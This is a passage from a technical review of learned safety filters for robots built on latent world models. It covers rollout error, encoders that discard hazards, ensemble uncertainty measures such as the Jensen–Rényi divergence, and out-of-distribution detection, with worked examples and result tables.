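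Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the learned dynamics pull rollouts towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. To show this, they reduced the latent states to two dimensions and drew arrows for the typical direction of movement in each area. A rollout from an unfamiliar start soon joined the main flow. By contrast, when they tested an ensemble model of physical states on a similar cheetah task, its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable and its uncertainty was high.

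The jumping car is an extreme case of the same effect. After the jump, the imagined car is on a familiar part of the map, where the model may predict its next move correctly, so low disagreement about that move is not a fault in the ensemble. But the real car is still in the rectangle, and a correct prediction from the wrong place does not remove the gap between the two cars. In the bound, the new error e can be zero while the existing gap d_k remains large.

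Disagreement is therefore a local estimate of the model's epistemic uncertainty about the next transition from an imagined state. It does not measure the error of the whole trajectory, which also depends on whether the real system would be in that state.

Berger and colleagues also compared the reward that the model predicted in these rollouts with the reward that the simulator gave for the same action sequences. The predictions were accurate when images corrected the latent state, but systematically too high when the rollouts were purely imagined. The suggested reason is that a trained agent has spent much of its time doing well, so the familiar states tend to have high rewards.

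### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that disagreement does not track the error is stronger than the evidence for the attractor. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor plots as qualitative observations, not definitive findings. For each task, the plots show only the rollouts with the lowest and highest average uncertainty from the best training run. They are also two-dimensional, so they cannot show everything that happens in a 230-dimensional latent state. Berger and colleagues suggest that the attractor results from how such models learn their latent space, and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove it, but they do not test this explanation.

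Regression to the mean could also account for part of the fall in disagreement from unfamiliar starts. Those starts were chosen for their extremely high disagreement, so the states that follow will tend to have less, even without an attractor. This cannot explain the result from familiar starts, where disagreement was low from the beginning and stayed low as the error grew.

The reward result has another possible explanation. Dreamer trains its policy inside the world model, so the policy may have learned to choose actions whose rewards the model overestimates. The experiment does not separate this selection effect, which is also found in planners, from the attractor effect.

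*Biased Dreams* measured rewards, not safety margins. The recordings determine whether familiar states are also safe. Seo and colleagues trained their Jenga filter on 720 trajectories, only 90 of them failures, so if its rollouts drift towards familiar states, they will probably drift towards safe ones. If a dataset contained many collapsed towers, rollouts could instead drift towards failure and cause false alarms.

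### What this means for a safety filter

*Biased Dreams* has no experiments with a safety filter, so the consequences for filters have to be worked out from the equations. UNISafe counts a transition as a failure if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 and shows two invented rollouts that both leave the familiar region and then return.

| Uncertainty at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
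|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden departure | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Gradual departure | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.55 |

In the sudden departure, step 2 exceeds the threshold and counts as a failure. The safety value reflects the worst moment of a path, so the low uncertainty at steps 4 and 5 cannot cancel the warning. With γ = 0.9999, the warning reaches states long before the departure almost undiminished. A filter that used only the uncertainty at the end of the rollout would miss the departure, as would one that used the average over all five steps, because that average is 0.30, below the threshold.

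The gradual departure has slightly higher total uncertainty but never exceeds the threshold at any single step, so the filter detects no failure. The rollout then ends in a familiar state with a good margin. Taking the minimum over time therefore protects against the attractor effect only if at least one step is uncertain enough to count as a failure.

Taking the maximum over actions makes this gap matter more. If one action leads to a sudden departure and another to a gradual one, the first receives a negative value and the second may receive a positive one. The fallback policy will then choose the gradual departure, even if both actions lead to the same accident. Such a choice may rarely arise in real models, and no experiment has yet measured how often it does.

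At run time, UNISafe also checks the uncertainty of the proposed action directly. This check starts from a latent state that the current image has just corrected and looks only one step ahead, which suits disagreement because it is a local measure. If the value function misses a sudden departure, the check can still stop the robot just before it happens. But one step of warning may not be enough, as with the jerked bag of Skittles.

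### Shorter rollouts

The simplest remedy is to use shorter rollouts. With e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 11.6 after 50 steps but only 0.06 after five. In 2019, Janner, Fu and colleagues applied this idea in model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts many short rollouts from states in the real data. Together, the rollouts still cover the relevant situations, but each stays close to something the system has experienced.

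In 2020, Yu, Thomas and colleagues adapted the approach to learning from a fixed dataset. Their method, MOPO, also subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. Unlike a safety filter, MOPO maximises a sum of rewards, so later rewards can outweigh the penalty for one uncertain step. *Biased Dreams* suggests that the model may overestimate those later rewards.

A fixed rollout length is crude because some rollouts go wrong after three steps and others are still accurate after 50. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) introduced Infoprop, which sets a stopping point for each rollout. Many earlier methods pick a random member of the ensemble at each step and follow its prediction, which adds the disagreement between members to the randomness of the system. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) states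 that such rollouts systematically overestimate randomness as model errors accumulate. Infoprop instead estimates how much of the spread comes from epistemic uncertainty and removes that part from the prediction.

Infoprop then calculates how uncertain the real next state remains once the model's prediction is known. This information loss is zero if all ensemble members agree exactly. A rollout stops if either the loss in one step or the total loss so far exceeds its limit. Frauenknecht and colleagues set the one-step limit at the 99th percentile of the losses on real data. They set the total limit at 100 times the 1st percentile, which allows about 100 very precise steps or a smaller number of less precise ones.

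On a simulated hopper, Infoprop's rollouts stayed close to the distribution of the real data for up to 100 steps, while MBPO's had spread widely after 11. Agents trained with Infoprop learned better than those trained with MBPO on several tasks, but their learning became unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the part of the agent that estimates future rewards had overfitted to the imagined data, so accurate rollouts were not enough to keep learning stable.

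A running total would help detect the gradual departure in the table. With a budget of 1.2, the rollout would stop at step 4, although no single step exceeds 0.5. But Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop only on models of physical states, where disagreement rises with the error. In an RSSM that starts from a familiar state, disagreement stays low while the error grows. The total would rise at about the same rate whether the rollout was right or wrong, so the budget would be little more than a fixed limit on rollout length.

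Stopping a rollout early also means that a safety filter needs a value for the last state, which matters less when collecting training data. Even if a rollout ends after five steps, the Bellman equation requires this value, and it comes from the same network. Shorter rollouts therefore reduce the number of badly distorted states in training, but they do not shorten the horizon that γ sets. If the rollout stops because the model has become unreliable, using the network's estimate there could bring back the false safety that stopping was meant to avoid. Counting the stop as a failure would avoid this but would make the filter more cautious.

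### Carrying the error along with the plan

Another approach requires every part of the imagined path to be reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter, called UPSi. It has no learned safety value. At each step, it searches for a short sequence of actions that changes the proposed action as little as possible and ends in a region where a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

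UPSi surrounds the predicted path with a tube that should contain every state the real system could reach. The tube grows much as the gap does in the textbook bound. At each step, the dynamics stretch the existing tube, and the filter adds that step's new randomness. The filter also adds an allowance for the approximations in this calculation. The whole tube must stay clear of forbidden states and inside the region where the ensemble's predictions agree well enough, so a plan cannot pass through an unfamiliar region even if it returns to a familiar one.

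In a test with a pole on a cart, all 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the predicted tube, although the researchers had supplied some constants of the system that would often be unknown in practice. They also tested a simplified filter, without the formal guarantees, on a pendulum, the cart and a simulated drone. The simplified filter led to fewer safety violations during learning than an earlier filter that used an ensemble but did not require the path to stay in well-known regions. The difference was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum.

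This requirement still depends on disagreement at each step, so a gradual departure that stays below the limit could pass too. UPSi is also slow because it must solve a difficult optimisation problem before every action. Frauenknecht and colleagues name real-time use as future work. The drone has 12 state variables, whereas the latent state in UNISafe's arm tasks has 1,536.

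## Can the encoder make an unfamiliar scene look familiar?

The error bound for long rollouts assumed that the imagined and true latent states start equal, because a camera image has just corrected the model. But the encoder's output for the current scene can still leave something out. Suppose the encoder gives the same z to a maze with a block in the robot's way and to the same maze with a clear path. The filter then cannot distinguish the two mazes, however good its dynamics are.

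Mootz and colleagues state in a proposition that a latent filter must make the same decision about a proposed action in any two situations with the same z, because its only inputs are z and the action. If the action is safe in one situation and leads to failure in the other, the decision is wrong in one of them. A better margin function, safety value or threshold cannot fix this, and neither can an ensemble that predicts the next latent state, because it also works from z and the action.

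Two situations can end up with the same or nearly the same latent state in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor never saw the hazard | Heat in an ordinary colour image | Another sensor, or memory of earlier observations |
| The encoder discarded the hazard | A block that is in the image but not in z | A different encoder |
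| A novel scene landed on a familiar latent state | An unseen maze encoded as one from the training data | New recordings, or a check of the image itself |

The same proposition separates the top row from the middle one. If two situations produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent state, so a second encoder can recover only information in the observation that the first one discarded.

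### Why training may drop the hazard

An encoder learns to keep whatever lowers its training loss, and a small hazard may hardly affect that loss. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, an object of 16 pixels covers 0.4% of the picture. If the decoder replaces it with background, the average pixel error barely rises. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) says that training for reconstruction does not necessarily preserve safety-relevant information. It says the same of the objectives common to DINOv2 image networks, which reward similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. If the alterations include colour changes, for example, such a network might learn to ignore the glow of a hot plate.

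Some world models have no decoder. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains its encoder and dynamics together so that the predicted next latent state matches the encoded one. An encoder that gave every image the same latent state would make prediction trivial, so designers add a second loss term that keeps the latent states spread out.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that this is not enough. For some systems, both terms can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode, meaning every part of the state that grows by itself unless a controller corrects it. A made-up system with two variables shows how:

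- u_{t+1} = 1.1 u_t + a_t
- s_{t+1} = 0.5 s_t + a_t

Here u could be the tilt of a pole, which grows by 10% per step, and s a vibration that halves each step. Suppose s follows a standard Gaussian distribution in the data and the encoder outputs z = s. The latent dynamics z_{t+1} = 0.5 z_t + a_t are then exact, so the prediction error is zero, and the latent states are spread out as the second term requires. But z does not include the tilt. Without correction, a tilt of 0.01 exceeds 1 within 50 steps, and a controller that uses only z cannot stop it. The prediction loss does not penalize the encoder for dropping u, because the model only has to predict z.

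The proof shows that training can have this result, but not that it always will. Toso and colleagues also trained models on images of a simulated pole on a cart. With the standard loss, a linear controller designed from the latent dynamics kept the pole upright in none of ten trials. But with the same models, planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten, so the encoder must have kept some information about the pole's tilt.

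Their remedy is to train the model to reconstruct a whole sequence of actions from the latent states at its beginning and end. The linear controller then succeeded in all ten trials. For linear systems, they prove that if the training actions are varied enough, perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction of the state that the actions can reach within the sequence. But the actions cannot move a fixed obstacle, so the proof does not guarantee that the encoder will keep information about it.

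### When the camera cannot see the hazard

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies heat, a hazard that an ordinary camera barely shows. In the paper's simulation, a vehicle warms up on a round hot plate and cools down elsewhere. It fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An infrared image shows the heat directly, but a colour image shows a burn only after the vehicle has left the plate.

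The researchers recorded 4,000 trajectories of random driving and trained two world models, one on colour images and one on colour and infrared. They then trained a safety filter in each and placed the vehicle, cool and at rest, on the plate. With infrared, the fallback policy accelerated the vehicle off the plate before it overheated. With colour alone, the vehicle stayed on the plate until it overheated.

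The safety value explains this behaviour. In the colour-only model, a vehicle on the plate never looks burnt, so its worst margin stays good for as long as it remains there. Leaving might reveal a burn. The maximum over actions therefore favours staying, and the fallback policy keeps failures out of view without preventing them.

For the hardware test, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and could move it only up or down. The researchers collected 180 trajectories by remote control and used 140 for training. A program labelled a frame as a failure if the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. In 20 runs, the colour-only filter lifted the pan only 15% of the time, while the filter with both cameras lifted it consistently.

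The colour-only filter usually took over in time, at an average brightness of 0.587, which is below the limit, though the spread was wide. But its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure, so the fallback policy learned not to lift it, even though lifting was the only way to safety.

### Measuring what the observations reveal

To find such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimated the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

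I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference, divided by H(Y), is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and used its prediction loss in place of H(Y | X). Since that loss can't be lower than H(Y | X), the result is a lower bound, and a poor classifier would make the observations look less informative than they are.

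They also tested whether the latent state could be used to classify the present situation after five steps of history, and to predict failure over the next 16 steps without new images.

| Test | Colour only | Colour and infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Share of label uncertainty removed, simulation | 0.182 | 0.903 |
| Share of label uncertainty removed, wax | 0.221 | 0.853 |
| F1 score for the present state, wax | 0.921 | 0.999 |
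| F1 score over 16 imagined steps, wax | 0.899 | 0.986 |

The mutual information differs clearly between the sensors, although the wax estimate comes from only four test trajectories. The F1 scores make the colour-only model look nearly adequate because about 90% of the wax states were safe, and a model can score well by recognising ordinary safe states. Over 16 imagined steps, both models wrongly classed about 2% of all states as safe, but the colour-only model had far more false alarms, 14.8% against 0.4%. A false alarm about lifting was enough to disable the fallback policy.

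The remedy was to use the infrared camera only during training. The new model received colour images but was trained to reconstruct both colour and infrared. The colour images still removed only 15% of the label uncertainty, since no training method can add information to a picture. But the latent state also contains a memory of earlier images and actions, and the model learned from the infrared targets how heat changes over time. Its F1 score over 16 imagined steps rose to 0.943, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 runs.

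The new filter could predict that lifting would help but not exactly when to lift, and it often took over earlier than necessary. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) applies the same general approach to reinforcement learning, using information available only in training, and reports better safety and performance than existing safe methods.

Memory helps only if earlier observations contained some clue. In another hardware task, Kim and colleagues' robot pours from an opaque bottle, so the camera does not show whether there is rice inside. A spill is hard to predict from images, although it is easy to see once it happens. A touch sensor on the gripper gives some evidence before the spill.

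The filter for this task predicts the outcome of the next 16 actions and compares the highest probability of a spill with a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction so that the filter would accept at most 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. With the touch sensor, the threshold was 0.24. With the camera alone, it was 0.02, so even a 2% predicted chance of a spill stopped the robot. Conformal prediction can keep the error rate down when information is missing, but the filter may then reject many more action sequences.

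### How many safe actions must the filter refuse?

Mootz and colleagues set out to measure this effect for any encoder. They call an action a hazard if, after it, a backup policy can no longer prevent a failure, and safe otherwise. Each recorded transition has a latent state, an action and one of these two labels. Two transitions almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the researchers group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous transition.

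A small example with 100 safe transitions and ten hazards shows the calculation.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |

Cells 2 and 3 contain hazards and hold 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.60.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j recorded hazards. The filter must refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, so the number of safe transitions it refuses is at least the sum of a_j over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

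The result applies to the recorded data and the chosen cells. In the example, a filter that allowed the single hazard in cell 2 would refuse 10% of the safe transitions instead of 60%. Smaller cells tend to lower the overlap, which would be zero if every transition had its own cell. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, but it cannot separate two transitions with the same latent state and action.

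For this reason, the overlap is useful mainly for comparing encoders at the same resolution. *Latent Safety Filters* proposes a related measure, the fiber defect, which is how much true safety varies among states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, whereas the overlap can be computed from labelled recordings alone.

### A block that disappears from the latent state

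Mootz and colleagues tested three encoders in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, they placed a block at random in one of the maze's seven free cells. The encoders received two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images showed the block. Each action was five pushes. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked. An action was a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed.

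The data consisted of 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions. The three encoders differed in how they used the safety labels:

- The planner latent came from a world model of the type that Toso and colleagues developed, with action reconstruction and no safety labels.
- The jointly trained latent came from the same type of model, but with the prediction of safety labels added to its loss.
- The safety latent came from a separate, smaller encoder that learned from safety labels alone, while the planner kept using the original world model.

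To measure overlap, the researchers divided each latent space into 100 clusters and the actions into nine groups. They then trained the same kind of classifier on each latent and used conformal prediction to set each classifier's threshold so that it would accept at most 2% of hazards on average.

They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair had the same ball, velocity and action, but the block stood in a different place, so the action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter separated a pair if it accepted the action in the safe scene and refused it in the hazardous one. All entries in the table are shares.

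| Measure | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| All hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Block hazards accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Goals reached by the planner | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The scene pairs are the clearest evidence that the planner's encoder had discarded information about the block. Its latent states for the two scenes in a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer together than those for unrelated hazard scenes. The planner's filter always made the same decision in both scenes. In 484 pairs it refused both actions, including the safe one, and in the other 116 it accepted both, including the one that hit something.

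Action reconstruction did not preserve information about the block. This is consistent with the limit of Toso and colleagues' proof, since pushing the ball never moves the block. The block also stays still throughout an episode, so leaving it out makes the model's predictions little worse except when the ball hits it. Mootz and colleagues did not test either explanation. Adding the safety labels to the world model's loss changed surprisingly little.

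The hazard rows show that all three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as conformal prediction guarantees. But the filter on the planner latent accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. The guarantee covers only the average over all hazards, and the walls, which never move, caused enough of them to keep that average low.

In the planner test, the ball could reach its goal in 109 of 150 episodes. The bottom row of the table gives the share of those episodes in which it did. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of these goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter on the safety latent cut these shares to 6% and 1% without reducing the number of goals reached. With the other two filters, at most 1% of episodes ended against a wall, partly because these filters often stopped the ball altogether.

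This comparison is not perfectly even, because in the planner test the safety latent used a classifier trained together with its encoder, while the other two used the standard one. This difference does not seem to explain the safety latent's advantage, since on recorded data its classifier refused slightly more safe actions than the standard one (19.4% against 16.1%). The choice of cells did not change the safety latent's ranking either. Its overlap was 0.52–0.54 with 50 clusters and 0.37 with 200, and the other two latents had much higher values in both cases. However, the advantage in refusals disappeared when the researchers tolerated 20% of hazards, as all three filters then refused about 4% of safe actions.

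The study covers one environment and one type of world model. It also provides little evidence about unfamiliar scenes, because the hazard that the encoder failed to encode was a block, and blocks appeared thousands of times in the training data, in every free cell of the maze.

### When a new scene resembles an old one

Perceptual hallucination, as in Hansen and Wang's unfamiliar maze, is closer to true novelty. The agent and the goal can appear in the right places while the walls belong to another maze, so every imagined rollout starts from the wrong layout.

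If the match is close enough, no signal computed from z can reveal the mistake. The ensemble was trained on many similar latent states, so its members' predictions may agree. z would also pass a test of how common it is in the training data. Even Hansen and Wang's round-trip residual, which they designed for this kind of hallucination, can fail to detect it. If z represents a training maze, the decoder produces a picture of that maze and the encoder turns the picture back into nearly the same latent state, so the residual is small.

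LatentSafe's spills with M&M's may have had a similar cause.

UNISafe is designed on the assumption that the robot starts in a familiar situation. Seo and colleagues warn in their appendix that after an unfamiliar camera image the filter may choose random or overconfident actions, or make a dangerous situation worse. They therefore add a rule for stopping, which uses the ensemble disagreement D(z, a) and its threshold ε:

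- If the predicted safety value of the proposed action is above the filter's threshold, the robot executes it.
- If it is not, and the fallback action has a disagreement of at most ε, the robot executes the fallback action.
- If the fallback action's disagreement is also above ε, the robot halts and a person has to intervene.

The reasoning behind the rule is that a working filter should always be able to find an action whose outcome the model can predict. In tests on altered Jenga scenes, a person steering the arm tried to grasp a block and pushed it dangerously to the right. When only the colour of the target block had changed, disagreement under the fallback policy stayed below the threshold and the filter suppressed the push as usual. When the scene looked very different from the training data, disagreement stayed too high and the robot halted. It also halted in several other unfamiliar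 scenes.

These are individual demonstrations without error rates. They show that a strange image can move the latent state far enough for the ensemble to disagree, and that a harmless change of colour need not stop the robot. None of them tests a scene that looks new to a person but that the encoder maps to a familiar latent state. The rule would fail on such a scene because D(z, a) would be low. Halting is usually safe beside a standing tower, but it might cause an accident while a tower is tipping.

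### Checking the image itself

A detector can use the camera image as well as z. The simplest such detector encodes the current image, decodes the result and compares it with the original. In the unfamiliar maze, the decoded walls would differ from the real ones, so the reconstruction error would be large. Unlike the round-trip residual, this comparison starts from the real image, so it detects the difference even when the latent state is familiar.

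Like reconstruction training, reconstruction error gives little weight to a small hazard, because the hazard changes few pixels. A good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the dynamics are reliable. A model might reconstruct an M&M's bag accurately and still predict that it will fold like a Skittles bag.

Another approach uses features from a large network trained on other data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a detector by Heng and Soh that builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It requires no training on the robot's task and flags images with a large Mahalanobis distance from familiar ones:

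d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the feature vector of the new image, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features of familiar images. The distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. A feature that is 2 units from its mean contributes a distance of 0.5 if its standard deviation is 4, but 20 if its standard deviation is 0.1.

A detector of this kind can pick up a difference that the world model's encoder has dropped, as long as the other network has kept it. The proposition about shared latent states applies to that network too, so the choice of features matters. *SEVI* (2026) reports a hardware test in which a robot plugs in a USB connector among new distracting objects, with different cables and a different visual layout. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the features of the network that judges safety, confirmed a substantial shift. But if those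 features had left out one of the new objects, the distance would not have reflected it.

For the detector to warn that a scene is unfamiliar to the filter, μ and Σ have to come from the filter's own training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested a filter on scenes that were absent from that data but probably resembled the training data of its underlying vision-language network. On one grasping task, the success rate still fell from 74% to 60%. A detector that compared these scenes with the network's training data might have found nothing unusual.

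Image detectors can also stop a robot unnecessarily. The purple Skittles bag and the recoloured Jenga block were both new to the camera, but the filters handled them correctly. And a novelty detector would not have helped in PointMaze, where the block was familiar, or on the hot plate, where a dangerously hot vehicle looked the same as a cool one.

An image detector is also limited to the scene in front of the robot, because an imagined rollout contains no new camera images to check. To steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them, a filter still needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty that it can compute from a predicted latent state and an action.

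## How can a model's ignorance be told apart from chance?

An RSSM draws its prior latent from a probability distribution, which is wide when the model cannot predict exactly what will happen next. Much of this uncertainty may be aleatoric, even where the model has learned the dynamics well, so the distribution's width may be a poor measure of the model's ignorance.

Suppose a robot arm gives a sealed bag of Skittles the same gentle shake a thousand times. The sweets settle differently each time, so the bag bulges in different places and the encoder infers different latent states. The prior that best fits all these states is wide, and a thousand more shakes would not narrow it. A filter that treated this width as danger would block the shake, even though no sweets can leave the bag.

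The prior can also be too narrow on unfamiliar transitions, because training compares it with the posterior only on recorded ones. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the usual proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and UNISafe uses it.

### A separate ensemble

Seo and colleagues first train the world model, then freeze it and encode all their recordings as transitions, each with a latent state, an action and the next latent state. They train an ensemble of five-layer networks on these transitions, using ten networks for the Dubins car and five for the arm tasks.

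Each network predicts a mean μ and a variance v for every component of the next latent state. For a component whose recorded value is y, the training loss is

(μ − y)²/v + log v

A larger v reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term of the loss. If the squared error averages s² in some situation, the loss averages s²/v + log v, which is lowest at v = s². Each network therefore learns how widely the outcomes scatter around its own prediction, which is its estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. After enough shakes of the bag, all members should predict the same mean and the same large variance, which indicates that the outcome is random.

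Ensembles often consist of several copies of the dynamics model. Seo and colleagues explain in their appendix why they did not copy the RSSM. Its encoder and dynamics learn together, so the latent state that each copy should predict keeps changing, which can make training unstable. An RSSM also learns by matching distributions, whereas standard ensemble training needs a fixed target. They also found that the spread an RSSM predicts is not a faithful estimate of chance. Other researchers have trained several dynamics models inside one world model by picking one at random at each training step, but in Seo and colleagues' tests this gave weaker latent representations and less reliable uncertainty estimates.

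A separate ensemble also needs little compute. On an ordinary desktop computer, computing the latent prediction and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds, and the ensemble uses 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The drawback is that the filter generates imagined rollouts with one model and measures uncertainty with others. If the RSSM has learned a transition badly but the five small networks have all learned it well, the networks' disagreement is low even though the imagined rollout contains the RSSM's error. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate module may not capture the world model's true uncertainty.

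### Total entropy minus average entropy

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' means. If two members predict means of −2 and 2 for a single component, the variance of the means is 4, whether each member predicts a variance of 1 or 16. With a variance of 1, the members predict clearly separate outcomes, so one observation would usually show which of them is right. But with a variance of 16, most outcomes fit either prediction.

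UNISafe uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which takes this difference into account. It is based on entropy, written H, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

D(z, a) = H(average of the K predicted distributions) − average of the K entropies

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the members' estimate of the part due to chance. If all members predict the same distribution, their average is also that distribution, so D is zero however wide the distribution is. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains the most common version, which uses Shannon entropy. In that version, D is a mutual information, the average amount by which uncertainty about the outcome would fall if one knew which member's parameters to use.

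An average of several Gaussians has no exact formula for its Shannon entropy, and estimating it by sampling is slow in a large latent space. Seo and colleagues therefore use Rényi's entropy of order 2, H₂(p) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx. Squaring an average of Gaussians produces only products of two Gaussians, and the integral of each product has an exact formula. Leaving out a constant that cancels later, it is

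G_ij = |C_i + C_j|^(−1/2) × exp(−½ (μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ (C_i + C_j)⁻¹ (μ_i − μ_j))

where μ_i is the mean that member i predicts and C_i its covariance, a diagonal matrix with the variances v on the diagonal. The divergence is then

D = −log(average of G_ij over all K² pairs) + average of log G_ii over the K members

For two members with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart, G_11 and G_22 are equal, and G_12 is smaller than them by the factor exp(−d²/4σ²). The common factor cancels, which leaves

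D = −log((1 + exp(−d²/4σ²))/2)

With d = 4, as in the example, D is about 0.675 for σ² = 1 and 0.117 for σ² = 16. The same gap between the means gives a much smaller D when both members predict a lot of noise.

The divergence also has a ceiling. As the two means move apart, the exponential goes to zero and D approaches log 2, or about 0.693. For K members the ceiling is log K, which is about 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten. At σ² = 1, doubling d from 4 to 8 quadruples the variance of the means but raises D only from 0.675 to 0.693. The ceiling is not a problem for a filter that only compares D with a threshold, as long as the threshold is above the values of D for familiar transitions and below the ceiling.

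D can reach its ceiling quickly in a large latent space because the exponent sums over all components, and the arm tasks have 1,536. If two members' means differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation in each component, the exponent is about −15 and D is almost exactly log 2. The score therefore depends heavily on how accurate the members' learned variances are.

Seo and colleagues call the variance of the means "total uncertainty" and write that it mixes ignorance with chance. The name is questionable, because a standard formula splits the total variance of an ensemble's prediction into the average predicted variance, which represents chance, and the variance of the means, which represents ignorance. In the example with σ² = 16, the total is 16 + 4 = 20, of which 4 is ignorance. Uncertainty about a mean is a lack of knowledge even in a noisy situation. But noise can also affect the means,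 since each network may fit the random scatter in the recordings a little differently. The divergence gives such differences less weight, so it is better than the variance of the means at avoiding false alarms about harmless random events.

Berger and colleagues, who found that disagreement does not track the error of a long rollout, used a related measure, the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another learned safety filter, which builds on Infoprop and treats a prediction as trustworthy only if the entropy left by epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold.

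### How much does the separation help?

Seo and colleagues compared several detectors in the Dubins car experiment that left the whole failure region out of the training data. The car had to stay within 0.6 metres of a centre line, and all 1,000 training trajectories did so, which left the model's uncertainty about what lay outside this strip as the only sign of danger. For each detector, they set a threshold on the same held-out data, trained a safety value that counted anything above the threshold as a failure, and compared the resulting classifications with the exact solution on a grid.

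The variance-of-means detector used networks that predict only a mean. The maximum predicted variance is the largest spread that any ensemble member predicts, and is designed to estimate chance. The two density detectors flag inputs to which a separate network, a normalizing flow, assigns low probability. The RSSM ensemble has several dynamics models inside one world model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns, and the last column gives the share of drives from random starting states that stayed safe.

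| Detector | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.967 |
| Variance of means | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.938 |
| Density of (z, a) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.769 |
| RSSM ensemble | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.925 |
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.790 |
| Density of z | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.640 |

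The maximum predicted variance does clearly worse than the variance of the means, so measuring ignorance rather than chance matters even here. But the divergence's balanced accuracy is only about 0.01 higher than that of the variance of the means, and the figures have no error bars. The divergence leads only because it raises fewer false alarms on safe states. It missed 4.9% of the unsafe states, while the variance of the means, a simpler measure, missed 2.8%.

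The divergence's advantage is clearer in the drives, where it kept the car safe about three percentage points more often than the variance of the means did. The density of (z, a) has nearly the same balanced accuracy as the best measures, but it kept the car safe in only 77% of drives. It missed 13% of the unsafe states, and a fallback policy that maximises the safety value is likely to steer into some of them.

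The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice among the top four detectors. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold for the divergence by 0.3, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.71.

A small lead is expected in this task. The car's motion is deterministic and the images show its position, so there is little randomness to separate from ignorance. Seo and colleagues make the same point. In their block-plucking task, which is less predictable, far more episodes went unfinished with the variance of the means than with the divergence. The car experiment shows that ensemble disagreement can find a region missing from the data, but it is a weak test of the entropy formula.

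### Futures with more than one outcome

The closed formula requires each member to predict a Gaussian, which has a single peak. The fried egg either lands properly or flips over, so the distribution of its outcomes has two peaks. If these outcomes are equally likely and lie at 4 and −4 on some latent axis, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 16. It therefore peaks at 0, which represents the impossible outcome of an egg standing on its edge.

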